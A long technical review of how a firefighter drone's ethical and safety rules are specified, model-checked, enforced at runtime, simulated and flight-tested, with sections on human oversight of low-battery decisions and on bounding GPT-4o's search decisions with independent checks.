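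Getir Yaman and colleagues drew the firefighter drone's control software as a *state machine*, a diagram of the states the software can be in and the events that move it from one to another. They used RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. RoboChart's tools translate the diagram into the same notation as the rules, so a model checker can compare the two.

The drone first reads the wind speed and the air temperature. If the wind isn't strong and the temperature is above 35 °C, which the team treats as a possible fire, the drone starts recording with its camera. While recording, it checks every second whether a person is nearby and whether the battery is charged, and it sounds the alarm if it finds someone. When the battery becomes critical, the drone flies home. It must record for at least a second before it leaves, so it always checks for a person at least once.

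For each rule, the model checker searches for a sequence of events that the machine can produce but the rule forbids. Events that the rule doesn't mention can happen freely. The machine kept to Rule 2, which requires an alarm within two seconds when the camera starts near someone. It broke the original Rule 3, which forbids the drone to go home for five minutes after an alarm. The counterexample was:

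1. The wind is light and the temperature is 36 °C.
2. The camera starts.
3. A person is nearby, and the battery isn't sufficiently charged.
4. The alarm sounds.
5. One second passes.
6. The battery becomes critical.
7. The drone flies home.

The drone leaves 299 seconds too early. A failed check shows only that the design and the rule disagree. Here the rule was worse than the design, because a drone with a critically low battery may not have five minutes of power left. The experts' revised Rule 3 bans the flight home only if the battery was charged when the alarm sounded, so it allows this sequence.

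Of the nine rules that remained after the experts' revision, only the modified Rule 3 and Rule 13 matched what the modelled drone can do. Checking both took 14 seconds on a large server. The drone met the modified Rule 3 but failed Rule 13.

The pass is a little puzzling because the machine, as Getir Yaman and colleagues describe it, could sound the alarm while the battery is charged, detect a moment later that the battery is no longer charged, and fly home as soon as the battery becomes critical. That would break even the modified rule. They don't discuss this sequence, and some detail of the diagram may rule it out. Anyone who reuses the model should test this sequence separately.

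Rule 13 requires the drone to sound an alarm after its battery becomes critical and before it flies home, if someone is near dangerous heat. The drone fails this rule because it flies straight home without checking again for a person. Even if it sounded an alarm a second earlier, that alarm doesn't count, because the battery wasn't yet critical.

Getir Yaman and colleagues conclude that the design has to change but don't give a new one. The rule itself implies the repair:

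```
when the battery becomes critical while recording:
    read personNearby and temperature again
    if personNearby and temperature > MAX_TEMP
        sound the alarm, then go home
    otherwise
        go home
```

The new temperature reading matters as much as the new check for a person. The original machine reads the temperature only once, before it starts recording, so the reading could be many minutes old when the battery becomes critical. The repair should also set a deadline for the alarm, because Rule 13 doesn't include one.

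The method also works on the team's second example, a robot that helps people get dressed. The robot's design met four of the five rules the team checked. Under the fifth, if the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to agree with them on another attempt before it calls for support. But an engineer had required every support call to go through within one minute. If the user had just fallen and the robot was already making a call, it couldn't meet both requirements. The rules were consistent with each other, so only a check of the design could reveal the problem. A domain expert decided the one-minute limit was too strict.

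A design check covers every sequence the model can produce, which no number of flights could do. But it doesn't test the model's assumptions. In the York model, *personNearby* is always right, the loudspeaker always works and flying home uses no charge. The check can also become too slow as the model grows, and Getir Yaman and colleagues note that their model checker isn't optimised for models that include time.

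### Running the rules alongside the drone

With *runtime enforcement*, software watches a system while it runs and changes its actions to keep it within given rules. De Sanctis and colleagues built such a system for SLEEC rules, called SLEEC@run.time, and used the firefighter drone as their example. It has three parts:

- The *monitor* turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules use. For example, it could turn a detection by the camera software into "person nearby".
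- The *enforcer* applies the rules to those conditions and works out what the drone has to do.
- The *executor* translates each requirement, such as "go home", into commands for the drone.

The enforcer runs the rules as an *abstract state machine*, a program of "if–then" instructions that reads all the conditions at each step and updates its outputs. The researchers can analyse this program before the flight and run the same file during it, which avoids the errors a programmer might make when rewriting the rules as code. According to GSSI Robotics' *SLEEC@run.time*, the enforcer runs the program whenever the conditions change, and an operator can upload revised rules while the system is running. A fire service should probably allow such uploads only for rules that have passed the conflict checks.

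GSSI Robotics has published a record of one step for the drone. In that step, the camera is starting, a person is nearby, the temperature is 10 °C, the wind is strong and the battery isn't critical. The enforcer requires the drone to go home and doesn't require an alarm, as Rule 4 prescribes on either reading. The step took 40.33 milliseconds. A drone flying at 12 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time, so the delay isn't a concern, at least in this example.

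But the example doesn't test the choice between warning people and saving the battery. It also couldn't occur in the York design, where the camera starts only above 35 °C and never in strong wind. De Sanctis and colleagues don't report any flights with the system.

### What the published code requires

The drone's code contains five rules, but only two are active. Rule 4 covers what to do when the camera starts, and Rule A sends the drone home within a minute if the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C. The programmers disabled Rules 1 and 2 because they are redundant, and Rule 3 because it conflicts with Rule A. The code does not include Rule 13.

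With so few conditions, it is possible to trace by hand what the code requires in every situation. These are the results when the battery is critical:

| Air temperature | Camera starting, person nearby | Camera starting, nobody nearby | Camera not starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 °C | Go home within 1 minute | Sound alarm, and go home within 1 minute | Go home within 1 minute |
| 25 to 35 °C | Go home | Sound alarm | Nothing |
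| Above 35 °C | Nothing | Sound alarm | Nothing |

Only the bottom row matters for the warehouse. When it is hot and someone is near the fire, the code requires neither an alarm nor a flight home, so the drone's ordinary software determines what happens. In that row, the alarm sounds only when the drone has detected nobody.

The code can also require an alarm and a flight home at once, as the top row shows, because it stores the two requirements separately and doesn't prevent both from being true. This can be reasonable, since sounding the alarm while leaving is often the best use of the last charge. But the code doesn't specify an order, so the executor might start the flight home first and take the siren back to the teleoperators before sounding it. If a fire service wants the alarm first, it has to add that to the rules.

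When it is hot and nobody is near, the code requires an alarm but the York version of Rule 4 requires nothing, because the two teams group the "unless" clauses differently. A test therefore has to specify the expected result for this case.

The disabled version of Rule 3 contains another mismatch. The York rule forbids the drone from going home within five minutes of an alarm, but the code requires it to go home after five minutes. Even a drone with a nearly full battery would have to abandon its mission five minutes after every alarm. If someone re-enabled this rule without comparing it with the original, a conflict check might not reveal the difference, because the new requirement is logically consistent.

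Finally, the Gran Sasso code clears all requirements at the start of each step and recalculates them, whereas in the York version a triggered rule stays in force until the drone has obeyed it. Suppose the battery becomes critical at 24 °C and the drone must go home. If warm air from the fire then raises the reading to 26 °C, the York rule still requires the flight home, but the Gran Sasso code no longer outputs that requirement. Whether the drone still flies home depends on how the executor treats a requirement that has disappeared. This would be a good case to test, since temperatures near a fire can change quickly.

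### A larger test on an assistive robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same approach on an assistive robot for people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The robot's nine rules include when to encourage someone to exercise and when to call a nurse. Four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules.

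The team generated 750 test cases with random conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The enforcement software gave the expected answer every time. The robot received its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. The enforcement software accounted for 43.6 milliseconds of the average, including less than 2 milliseconds to apply the rules.

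A further 5,500 tests used artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules and up to 20 clauses in each. The time needed to apply the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but was still under 300 milliseconds with about 300 clauses. A firefighter drone with nine rules would need far less time.

The perfect score shows only that the software applies the rules as the team interprets them, not that the team's interpretation is what the rules' authors meant. The team worked out the expected answers using the same reading of "unless" as the code, so a similar test of the drone's Rule 4 would pass even where York's version requires something different. To catch these differences, the people who wrote the rules should fill in the expected answers without seeing the code. This would take minutes for the drone's two active rules, which involve only 24 combinations of camera,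 person, battery and temperature range. Testing all 24 would be easier than choosing random ones.

Three features of the robot tests would need to change for a drone:

- **The software ran on a separate computer.** The test robot, a small wheeled machine, received its instructions over Wi-Fi. A drone that relied on this arrangement would lose its rules together with its radio link, so the enforcement software has to run on board.
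- **Time limits were missing from the prototype.** The team also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot called ARI, which carried out the right actions. But although the rules can include delays and deadlines, the ARI prototype doesn't yet apply them. Almost every rule about a low battery needs one.
- **Fault recovery was outside the scope.** De Sanctis and colleagues leave it to the robot's own software. On a drone, the automatic return on a low battery is a form of fault recovery, so the enforcer and the autopilot could give opposite commands.

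The last of these is probably the hardest to solve. In the robot, the enforcer's instructions override planned tasks, but the robot must first reach a stable state where it can safely change tasks. A hovering drone is reasonably stable, but one that has begun a forced landing at 5% charge may not have time to stop. The fire service and its software supplier need to decide which autopilot failsafes the rules may override, and test each one.

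### Simulated flights

A simulator can test the rules and the autopilot together in simulated weather. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents one called DroneReqValidator. Testing starts from a written requirement, such as "drones must complete their missions in winds of 15 miles per hour". The tester chooses a real location, the weather, the drones and their sensors, then specifies conditions that must hold for the whole flight, such as a minimum distance between drones, areas they may not enter and places where they may land.

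The drone's own software then flies the mission in a three-dimensional simulation of the location, which can include people, traffic or a burning building. Monitoring programs record any broken condition, and the tester gets a report of where and when it happened. The simulator can also repeat a flight in increasingly strong wind, up to a limit the tester sets, to find the wind speed at which the drone fails.

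The team used the simulator to prepare for a search-and-rescue demonstration with a fire department's water-rescue team in August 2022. Four six-rotor drones were to search for people at a crowded beach. In simulation, the flight passed its test in winds of about 23 miles per hour (10 metres per second) but failed at 30 miles per hour (13 metres per second) because the wind blew the drone into the lake. In a second project, at an airbase, the simulator detected a flight that crossed a temporary no-fly zone.

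Five software engineers also tried the simulator in sessions of about 30 minutes. Four rated setting up a test as easy or very easy, and one as moderate. All five found the reports easy to analyse. The engineers came from the researchers' network, so they may have rated the simulator more favourably than strangers would.

Several of the simulator's features would help test the warehouse scenario. A tester could place a person beside a burning building and require the drone to land only in safe places, to catch a forced landing next to the fire. The airbase project included a 60-minute simulation of drones taking over from each other, as a relief drone would take over a warning. But the 2023 version couldn't yet introduce faults, such as a lost radio link or a failing battery, and Agrawal and colleagues left that for later work. They also tested the simulator with only one drone system and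 one type of autopilot, and warn that it will miss some faults if its physics differ considerably from the real drone's.

### Simulating pilots' mistakes

Pilots can cause failures that neither the rules nor the weather would. In spring 2023 a research drone crossed the edge of its permitted area and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), above the US limit of 400 feet. The pilot had set the throttle slightly too high before the flight, hadn't told the drone what to do at the boundary, and reacted too late. The drone belonged to Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, who argue in *HIFuzz* (2023) that blaming the pilot is short-sighted because a well-designed system should cope with ordinary mistakes.

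Their method adapts *fuzz testing*, in which a program feeds a system many varied inputs to find some that make it fail. Here the inputs are things a pilot might do, such as moving the throttle, changing flight mode or stopping the motors at the wrong moment. Testing has three levels:

| Level | Pilot | Drone | Tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software imitating a pilot | Simulated | 700 |
| 2 | Person with a real hand controller | Simulated | 29 |
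| 3 | Person with a real hand controller | Real | 1 |

The team based its tests on two incidents from its own records, the boundary crossing and a pilot's failed attempt to take control from the autopilot. The flight mode, throttle, wind and boundary settings could be combined in 160,524 ways. The team ran 700 simulated tests, which covered less than half a percent of these combinations. Software sorted the results into nine groups of similar flights, and the researchers took about an hour to pick 29 tests that looked informative. They then repeated those 29 tests with a person at the controls.

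Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 flights problematic. They agreed on only 17 flights at first and had to discuss the other 12, which shows how unclear correct behaviour can be when nobody has written down the expected result. In three tests, for example, the pilot used the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed immediately, as intended, and another flew back to its launch point. In the third test, the autopilot and the pilot gave the drone conflicting commands until it crashed.

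To cancel an automatic return in PX4 and keep warning someone, a pilot has to switch to another flight mode. In one test, the pilot switched to "stabilized" mode, which keeps the drone level but doesn't hold its position or height. The drone continued upwards to 377 metres and ended up more than 550 metres away before the tester ordered it to land. A pilot who made the same mistake over the warehouse would lose the drone's view of the person and much of the remaining charge. Chambers and colleagues suggest moving the switch for this mode to a less prominent place and having software detect drift after a sudden change of mode. A fire service could also remove the mode from its hand controllers if its pilots never need it.

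### Flying the real drone

Some faults appear only in real flights. For several months, the drone that Chambers and colleagues tested had a fault that occurred in about one of every seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. On another occasion, the drone estimated its altitude incorrectly on the way home and headed for a point so close to the ground that the pilot had to take over. Rules that treat "go home" as the safe option depend on the return working, so the return needs testing too.

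Before a test moves to a real drone, the team analyses what could go wrong, fixes the problems found in simulation and repeats the simulated tests. Only two tests had reached this stage by the time of the paper, and the team had flown one. That flight confirmed that a fix for an earlier problem worked.

One successful flight is only weak evidence that a drone follows its rules. A single take-off had only a one-in-seven chance of revealing the take-off fault, so the team would have needed about 20 take-offs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

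### Testing the warehouse conflict

None of these simulations or flights combined a critical battery, a person in danger and an alarm. The York check of Rule 13 comes closest, but it used only a model of a drone, whose battery never runs out. DroneReqValidator and HIFuzz ran real drone software, but their tests covered wind, boundaries and pilots' mistakes. The loudspeaker trials in Japan used real drones and listeners, but they measured whether people understood the message, and there was no fire.

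Testing each part separately isn't enough, because a good rule and a good autopilot can still interfere with each other. Take the draft rule proposed earlier for the warehouse drone. It applies when the charge falls to what the flight home needs plus a 10% reserve, and the warning takes about 75 seconds. On a 40-minute battery, the reserve is worth 240 seconds of flight. But PX4's distance-aware return starts when the remaining flight time falls to 1.1 times the flight home plus 100 seconds. That leaves:

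*seconds available for the warning = 240 − 100 − 0.1 × seconds to fly home*

| Headwind | Flight home | Time before PX4 starts the return |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 333 s | 107 s |
| 9 m/s | 667 s | 73 s |
| 10 m/s | 1,000 s | 40 s |

In a headwind of 6 metres per second, the drone has time to finish the warning. At 9 it is about two seconds short, and at 10 the autopilot would start the return just over halfway through the warning. The rule seems sound when read on its own, and the autopilot is working as its manual describes. A conflict check would miss the problem because the autopilot's failsafe isn't one of the rules, but a simulator that models the battery would find it if the tester tries a strong enough wind.

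The test matrix below is an example based on the draft rule. Unless a row lists different conditions, the drone is 2 kilometres from its dock in a headwind of 6 metres per second, so it must start flying home when its charge drops to 24%.

| Situation | Expected result | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody below and no fire | Flies home within 5 seconds, without an alarm | Design check, simulation |
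| Person below but no fire | Same | Design check, simulation |
| Person near a fire, clear view | Starts to warn within 5 seconds, plays the message for one minute, then flies home and lands with about 7% | Simulation, then real flight |
| Fire, with smoke hiding anyone below | Same, facing where people might be | Simulation with real thermal video, then real flight |
| Charge reading drops suddenly from 30% to 17% | Flies home at once, even if someone is near the fire | Simulation |
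| Headwind of 10 m/s | Completes the warning before the autopilot starts the return | Simulation |
| Radio link fails 10 seconds into the warning | Completes the warning, then flies home | Simulation, then real flight |
| Pilot cancels the return during the warning | Holds its position, and still has a working failsafe for an empty battery | Person with a real controller and simulated drone |
| Person appears two seconds after the drone turns for home | To be decided: the draft rule doesn't cover this case | Design check, once the rule exists |

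A drone would probably fail some of these tests at first. With PX4's default timing, for example, a drone set to return when it loses its link would turn for home about 15 seconds later, well before the warning ends. A drone running ArduPilot would fail the test in which the pilot cancels the return, unless the operator has set a second battery threshold.

In the real flights, the drone can take off fully charged while its software receives a false battery reading of 24%, so a mistake wastes a few minutes but doesn't lose the drone. A heated dummy can stand in for the person near the fire, with a sound meter beside it to check that the warning is loud enough to understand but not loud enough to hurt. The pilot should be able to override the test, and the team should watch the true charge on a separate display.

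Each simulated test should run many times with slightly different wind, sensor noise and timing. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. Twenty real flights without a failure would only show that the failure rate is probably below 14%, but they could expose faults that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

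## Which decisions should stay with a person, and is there time to make them?

Under the draft rule, the warehouse drone flies home with a tenth of its charge in reserve. If someone may be near the fire, it first gives a one-minute warning. A pilot watching the video may make a better decision, for example by recognizing that the figure by the wall is a firefighter, or someone who needs directions for another three minutes. How much say the pilot should have depends on how quickly a person can understand the situation and what the drone does in the meantime.

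### Four decisions in one low battery

| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the priority before the mission | People write and approve the rule | Software drafts the rule, and it applies unless someone objects | Software sets a priority that nobody has agreed to |
| Confirm that a person is in danger | No warning until the pilot confirms | The warning starts, and the pilot can stop it | Every detection sets off a warning, including false ones |
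| Cancel the return | The drone hovers until the pilot decides | The drone leaves unless the pilot cancels | The drone leaves even if the pilot can see that it shouldn't |
| Accept losing the drone | The drone stays too long to get home only if the pilot orders it | The drone stays, and the pilot can recall it | The drone stays whenever its software rates the warning above the drone |

People should set the priority themselves. They have days to do it, so automation would save nothing that matters.

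Confirming a danger suits a human on the loop, meaning that the drone warns people without waiting for the pilot, who supervises and can intervene. A needless warning uses about 2.5% of the battery's charge and may startle someone, while failing to warn could lead to a death. But the pilot must be able to silence the drone, because detection software produces many false alarms.

The drone should fly home unless the pilot cancels. Making it wait for approval is the worst arrangement, because it drains its battery while it waits.

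Losing the drone is different because nobody can undo it. The flight home against the wind takes 14% of the charge, so below that level the drone can't get back. PX4 would force a landing at 5%, about three and a half minutes later. Only a person should be able to keep the drone there below 14%, and that person should choose a landing place at the same time.

### The Notre Dame group's 17 questions

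A fire service can decide how to divide authority between people and drones using the 17 questions in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020). The questions cover what information people and drones need to exchange, when a person should step in, when a drone must provide an explanation, and when it should have more or less autonomy. The researchers developed them for the University of Notre Dame's DroneResponse system, partly with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana.

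The answers go into a diagram that links each automatic decision to the information and *permissions* it needs. For example, a drone follows a possible victim at once if it has permission to track people. Otherwise, it needs a person to confirm the sighting first. The pilot can change permissions during the flight, such as by withdrawing permission to track in weather that the vision software wasn't trained for.

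For the warehouse drone, the answers to some of the questions might be:

- **When should a person step in?** When the drone is due home and someone may be near the fire.
- **What must the drone explain?** Why it is about to leave or stay, with the charge left and a picture of the possible person.
- **What may it decide alone?** To give a one-minute warning and then fly home.
- **What limits its autonomy?** It may not hover directly above people or use the charge it needs for the flight home.
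- **What can the pilot change during the flight?** The pilot can forbid the alarm or allow a longer stay.
- **What extra support does the pilot then need?** Someone to watch the other drones.

Agrawal and colleagues also write that DroneResponse should alert the pilot before a low battery sends a drone home. If the drone is tracking a victim, it should first request a replacement from the other drones. A person can overrule the choice of replacement, and a responder can withdraw the drone's permission to return.

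In a man-overboard scenario that the team discussed with the US Navy, the software instead switches off the automatic return by default if a drone that can float finds someone and no other drone or rescuer is nearby. When the battery runs out, the drone lands on the water and marks the spot. A person can switch the return back on. This default makes sense at sea because the drone is still useful after it lands and is unlikely to hit anyone. Next to a burning building, the drone may land on people or be reached by the fire.

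People can also help by supplying information, without approving or rejecting anything. In a river rescue, the drone compares the rescue boat's arrival time with how soon another drone could deliver a float, and the crew can correct the boat's arrival time. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this joint decision-making with a drone that waits for instructions. At the warehouse, telling the software "the engine is one minute away" may be more useful than a yes or no.

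The 17 questions have had little testing. The team applied them to a building fire only in retrospect, using what firefighters had said in earlier meetings. It hadn't yet built the resulting behaviour into its drones. None of the questions covers how long a person has to answer.

### How fast a person can take over

Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, timed people's decisions about a single drone. They recruited 400 people online, with no flying experience required, and showed them videos of simulated drones in trouble. Six of the 20 scenarios involved a low battery. A beep started a 10-second warning. The video then stopped, and participants had 7 seconds to choose one of six actions, such as climbing or landing immediately.

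On average, they chose about 3 seconds after the warning ended, which is 13 seconds after the beep. They ran out of time in only about 3% of cases. Choosing well was harder. The team compared three alerts in the 13 scenarios where noticing the problem was enough to find the answer:

| Alert | Suitable action chosen |
|---|---|
| Beeps only | 49% |
| Beep and highlighted readings | 57% |
| Beep, highlighted readings and a spoken sentence | 68% |

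Across all 20 scenarios, even the best alert reached only 57%. Some participants made mistakes because they didn't know how much charge the drone needed to reach a landing place. A pilot deciding whether to keep a drone over the warehouse needs the same information, so the display should show it as minutes to spare.

Trained pilots would probably choose better than these participants. On the other hand, the participants had only one drone to watch and no other task. Nobody told them to answer as fast as possible either, so 13 seconds is a planning figure and not a limit on human speed. Even so, it is much longer than several of the deadlines in this case:

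| Deadline | Time allowed | Enough for a pilot who wasn't watching? |
|---|---|---|
| York rule: sound the alarm when the camera starts near someone | 2 seconds | No |
| Draft rule: start the warning | 5 seconds | No |
| PX4: pause before an automatic return | 5 seconds | No |
| From the draft rule's 24% charge to PX4's own return, in a headwind of 6 m/s | 107 seconds | Yes |

A person can't realistically approve an alarm within two seconds. If the York deadline matters, the software has to sound the alarm by itself and leave the pilot to stop it.

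PX4's five-second pause works only if the pilot already knows the return is coming. The default low-battery warning comes at 15% charge, but the distance-aware return would start at about 19%, so the pause could be the first notice the pilot gets. The operator should raise the warning level. A warning at 29% would give the pilot two minutes before the drone is due home at 24%.

A pilot who misses the pause but reacts soon afterwards loses little time or charge. Suppose the pilot cancels the return 13 seconds after it is triggered. By then the drone has hovered for five seconds and flown about 50 metres towards home. With the wind behind it, it can get back to where it was in about three seconds. Ignoring any climb, the delay has used about half a percent of the charge.

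Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* that firefighting systems often don't make clear when a person should take control, which can delay urgent action. They recommend countdown timers and alerts that combine sight, sound and touch, though they didn't measure takeover times. In their field trials, several firefighters found that audio messages added to the overload, and one preferred a call from a human operator. Speech helped Gundappa and colleagues' participants, but they weren't near a fire. The drone should therefore give its spoken alerts to the pilot, who can tell the crew what matters.

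### One pilot, several drones

A pilot with four video feeds may not be looking at the right one when a request arrives. Studies of people supervising several drones have mostly measured workload and accuracy, so they don't give a reaction time to replace the 13 seconds.

The most encouraging results come from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024). Six professional pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised about 30 simulated drones for an hour, and later about 76. Their measured workload stayed mostly in the normal range and didn't differ significantly between the two fleet sizes, although a computer model had predicted overload in both cases. Adams and colleagues conclude that adding drones does not in itself harm a pilot's performance when the drones are highly automated.

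That may be true of deliveries, but a fire is different. Wing's drones can respond to unexpected events on their own, and the pilots mostly watched a display of nearby crewed aircraft. All six pilots also had the larger fleet second, after they had practised.

One part of the test resembles a low-battery request more closely. Towards the end of the hour, a text weather report changed to high winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause the flights. Although they knew roughly when to expect an update, a few still hadn't paused them about two minutes later, probably because they hadn't noticed the new text. By then, the warehouse drone would have finished its warning and left.

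Changing the number of drones can also affect people's accuracy. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding eight drones made people less accurate and removing eight made them more accurate. Their workload barely changed, so measuring it wouldn't have revealed the extra mistakes. Adding or removing four drones had no clear effect on accuracy.

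Researchers often estimate how many drones one person can control with a figure called *fan-out*, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form:

*fan-out = time a drone is active ÷ time it needs from the pilot*

If each drone needs 15 seconds of attention every five minutes, the fan-out (the number of drones one pilot can handle) is 300 ÷ 15 = 20. But this average doesn't account for two drones needing the pilot at once. Even with four drones, when one needs the pilot, the chance that the pilot is busy with at least one of the other three is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, so about one request in seven would have to wait.

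This assumes that requests arrive at random. Drones that took off together and are flying in the same wind will run low at about the same time, so the real figure at a large fire would be higher. Staggering the launches would spread out the requests.

### Explanations, overload and misplaced trust

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied how much a drone system should explain to the person supervising it. They first showed 26 students on a drone-software course recordings of simulated missions, which included an automatic return to the launch point. When several things happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or verify all of them. The team then shortened the explanations and showed each event with the drone's response, next to that drone on the map.

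In the main study, 78 people recruited online each watched one of five missions lasting about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. None of the missions included a low-battery return. The nearest equivalent was a mechanical failure that triggered a request for manual control.

When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of the online participants understood both from brief explanations, compared with 48% from detailed ones. Only about 16 people on average watched each video, so the gap is two or three people and could be due to chance. But the comments support shorter explanations, since the most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

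The results on trust are more worrying. In one mission, a drone mistook an object for a person and began tracking it, and five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. Online participants answered 23% of the questions about this mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a similar mission in which the drone was right. When two drones reported events, only about 20% of the online participants said they had checked both video streams.

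People were better at responding to a clear request for help. Six of the seven experts noticed the blinking signal for manual control and said they would have taken over. They were only watching a recording, though, so they didn't have to land the drone.

A pilot who sees "person detected" next to a "confirm" button will therefore probably press it, whether or not anyone is there. The fire service would have a record of human approval but little extra protection against mistakes. It would be better to ask the pilot to mark anyone they can see in the picture before showing them the software's answer. This also gives the pilot a chance to find someone the software missed.

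Participants correctly reported about four details on average, so Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest limiting an explanation to four pieces of information. For the warehouse drone, these could be the picture, the minutes to spare, what the drone will do next, and when.

### Language models as decision-makers

A large language model could take over some of the pilot's work, and the Notre Dame group has tried this for search and rescue. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judges whether a clue such as a backpack or broken glasses is relevant and proposes where to search next. It can then give the task to the drone that found the clue, pass it to the other drones or ask a person.

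Because the model can be wrong, separate software checks its plan before the drone acts. This check, which the team calls a *cognition envelope*, estimates how likely the missing person is to be in the proposed area and whether the search would take too much time or power. If the plan fails the check, it goes to a person. An independent check helps because a model that reviews its own plan can repeat the same mistake.

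While the drone waits for a person to decide, it continues its current action. That is sensible during a search, because the drone can keep covering ground. But if the drone is hovering over a fire with a critically low battery, waiting uses up the charge it needs to fly home. A request to a person therefore needs a time limit and a safe action for the drone to take if no answer arrives in time.

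Another design from the group lets the language model help decide when to ask a person. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), one stage lists safety, legal and ethical concerns, and another lists the decisions a person must make, such as whether to approve a flight into prohibited airspace. If the second list is empty, the software skips the approval step, so a concern the model overlooks would never reach a person.

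The same article shows how inconsistent a model's judgement can be. In a search for a cyclist on a red bicycle, the researchers asked twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant, and got one yes and one no. Models from late 2026 are much more capable and would probably make this mistake less often. But a drone doesn't need a language model to decide when to consult a person about a low battery, because a fixed charge level is easier to test and always gives the same result in the same situation.

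A language model is more useful for describing a scene to a busy pilot or translating a warning into the language of the people below. The drone still needs a recorded message as a backup, because a model like GPT-4o runs on a company's servers, and a drone that loses its link may lose contact with both the model and the pilot.

### What the drone should do if nobody answers

When the drone gets no answer, the pilot may be busy, still thinking or away from the screen, or the answer may have been sent but not received. PX4 waits 10 seconds by default before it treats a link as lost, so until then the drone's software can't distinguish a broken link from a slow pilot. The drone's default action should therefore be the same in every case.

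For the warehouse drone, a reasonable default is:

1. At 29% charge, the display tells the pilot that the drone is due home in two minutes and what it will do first.
2. At 24%, the drone follows the draft rule and flies home, after a one-minute warning if someone may be near a fire. The pilot can forbid the warning. Getting into position takes about 15 seconds, so the pilot has time to object without using extra charge.
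3. Only an explicit order keeps the drone there longer. The order expires after a set time, or when the drone has just enough charge to get home.
4. To keep the drone past that point, the pilot has to give a separate order that includes a landing place.

If the link fails after the pilot has extended the stay, the drone can stay for the approved time and then leave. The operator has to set the autopilot's lost-link and low-battery actions to allow this, or those actions will interrupt the warning.

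The strongest argument for starting the warning without approval comes from the earlier minute-by-minute comparison. With those illustrative inputs, the first minute of warning avoids 5.2 deaths per 1,000 cases and causes 0.09. If a pilot had to approve the alarm first, a perfect pilot would refuse in the 35% of cases where nobody is there, which would avoid 35% of 0.09, or about 0.03 deaths per 1,000 cases. But each time the pilot failed to approve a warning that someone needed, its benefit would be lost. Requiring approval would be worthwhile only if this happened in fewer than about 0.03 ÷ 5.2 = 0.6% of cases. Gundappa and colleagues' participants ran out of time five times as often as that, and often chose wrongly when they did answer.

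The calculation leaves out the harm from startling people and the risk that they stop listening after several false alarms. If a town's drones sounded many needless warnings, having a person approve warnings first could become worthwhile. The comparison also applies only to the first minute. By the third minute, the average risk is greater than the benefit, so the drone should stay only if a pilot can see a reason.

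*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues against fixing a machine's ethical choices entirely in advance, because people disagree about what matters and their preferences change with the situation. It proposes that machines learn these preferences while running and negotiate between them, within fixed legal and safety limits. Two of its four authors work at the Gran Sasso Science Institute, whose researchers also built the software that runs fixed rules for the firefighter drone.

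Their example is a drone that monitors the environment and has to balance data quality against privacy and disturbance to wildlife. That drone can adjust its behaviour over weeks. The warehouse drone has less than two minutes between its due time and the autopilot's return, and the person beside the fire can't take part in a negotiation. A drone that negotiates would also need a default in case the negotiation didn't finish in time.

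Autili and colleagues are right that a default can become unsuitable during a mission. For instance, once the crew arrives, a siren is less necessary and may interfere with their radio messages. The pilot should then be able to switch the drone from "warn, then leave" to "leave quietly", well before the battery runs low. There should be few such options, because Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which frequent changes to a machine's autonomy left operators less aware of what it was doing.

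## What do firefighters and rescue teams want from these drones?

The draft rule for the warehouse drone is based on battery calculations, loudspeaker trials and researchers' judgement, but firefighters would have to work underneath the drone. In interviews, they mostly want information from it that a siren doesn't provide, such as where the fire is and who needs help, and they often want a person to pass that information on.

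### Two exercises in Switzerland

In *Firefighters’ Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) sent two drones to the regular exercises of two Swiss volunteer fire departments in autumn 2022. Most earlier studies had only shown firefighters descriptions, pictures or videos of drones. In one exercise a smoke machine imitated a burning building, and in the other the organisers lit a fire in a forest. The researchers interviewed 50 of the 95 participants afterwards.

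| Role | Took part | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 59 | 18 |
| Commanders running the operation | 2 | 1 |
| Exercise commanders, who planned the drill | 4 | 4 |
| Drone officers | 2 | 2 |
| Bystanders | 22 | 22 |
| Victims | 6 | 3 |

The firefighters had to attend, and they knew little about the drones beforehand. That makes the sample more useful, because volunteers for a drone study may like drones more than their colleagues do. The bystanders had other things to do, such as playing volleyball behind the building, so that they wouldn't notice the fire at once. Unlike the evacuees in most drills, they could ignore the drone, although they knew they were in a fire exercise.

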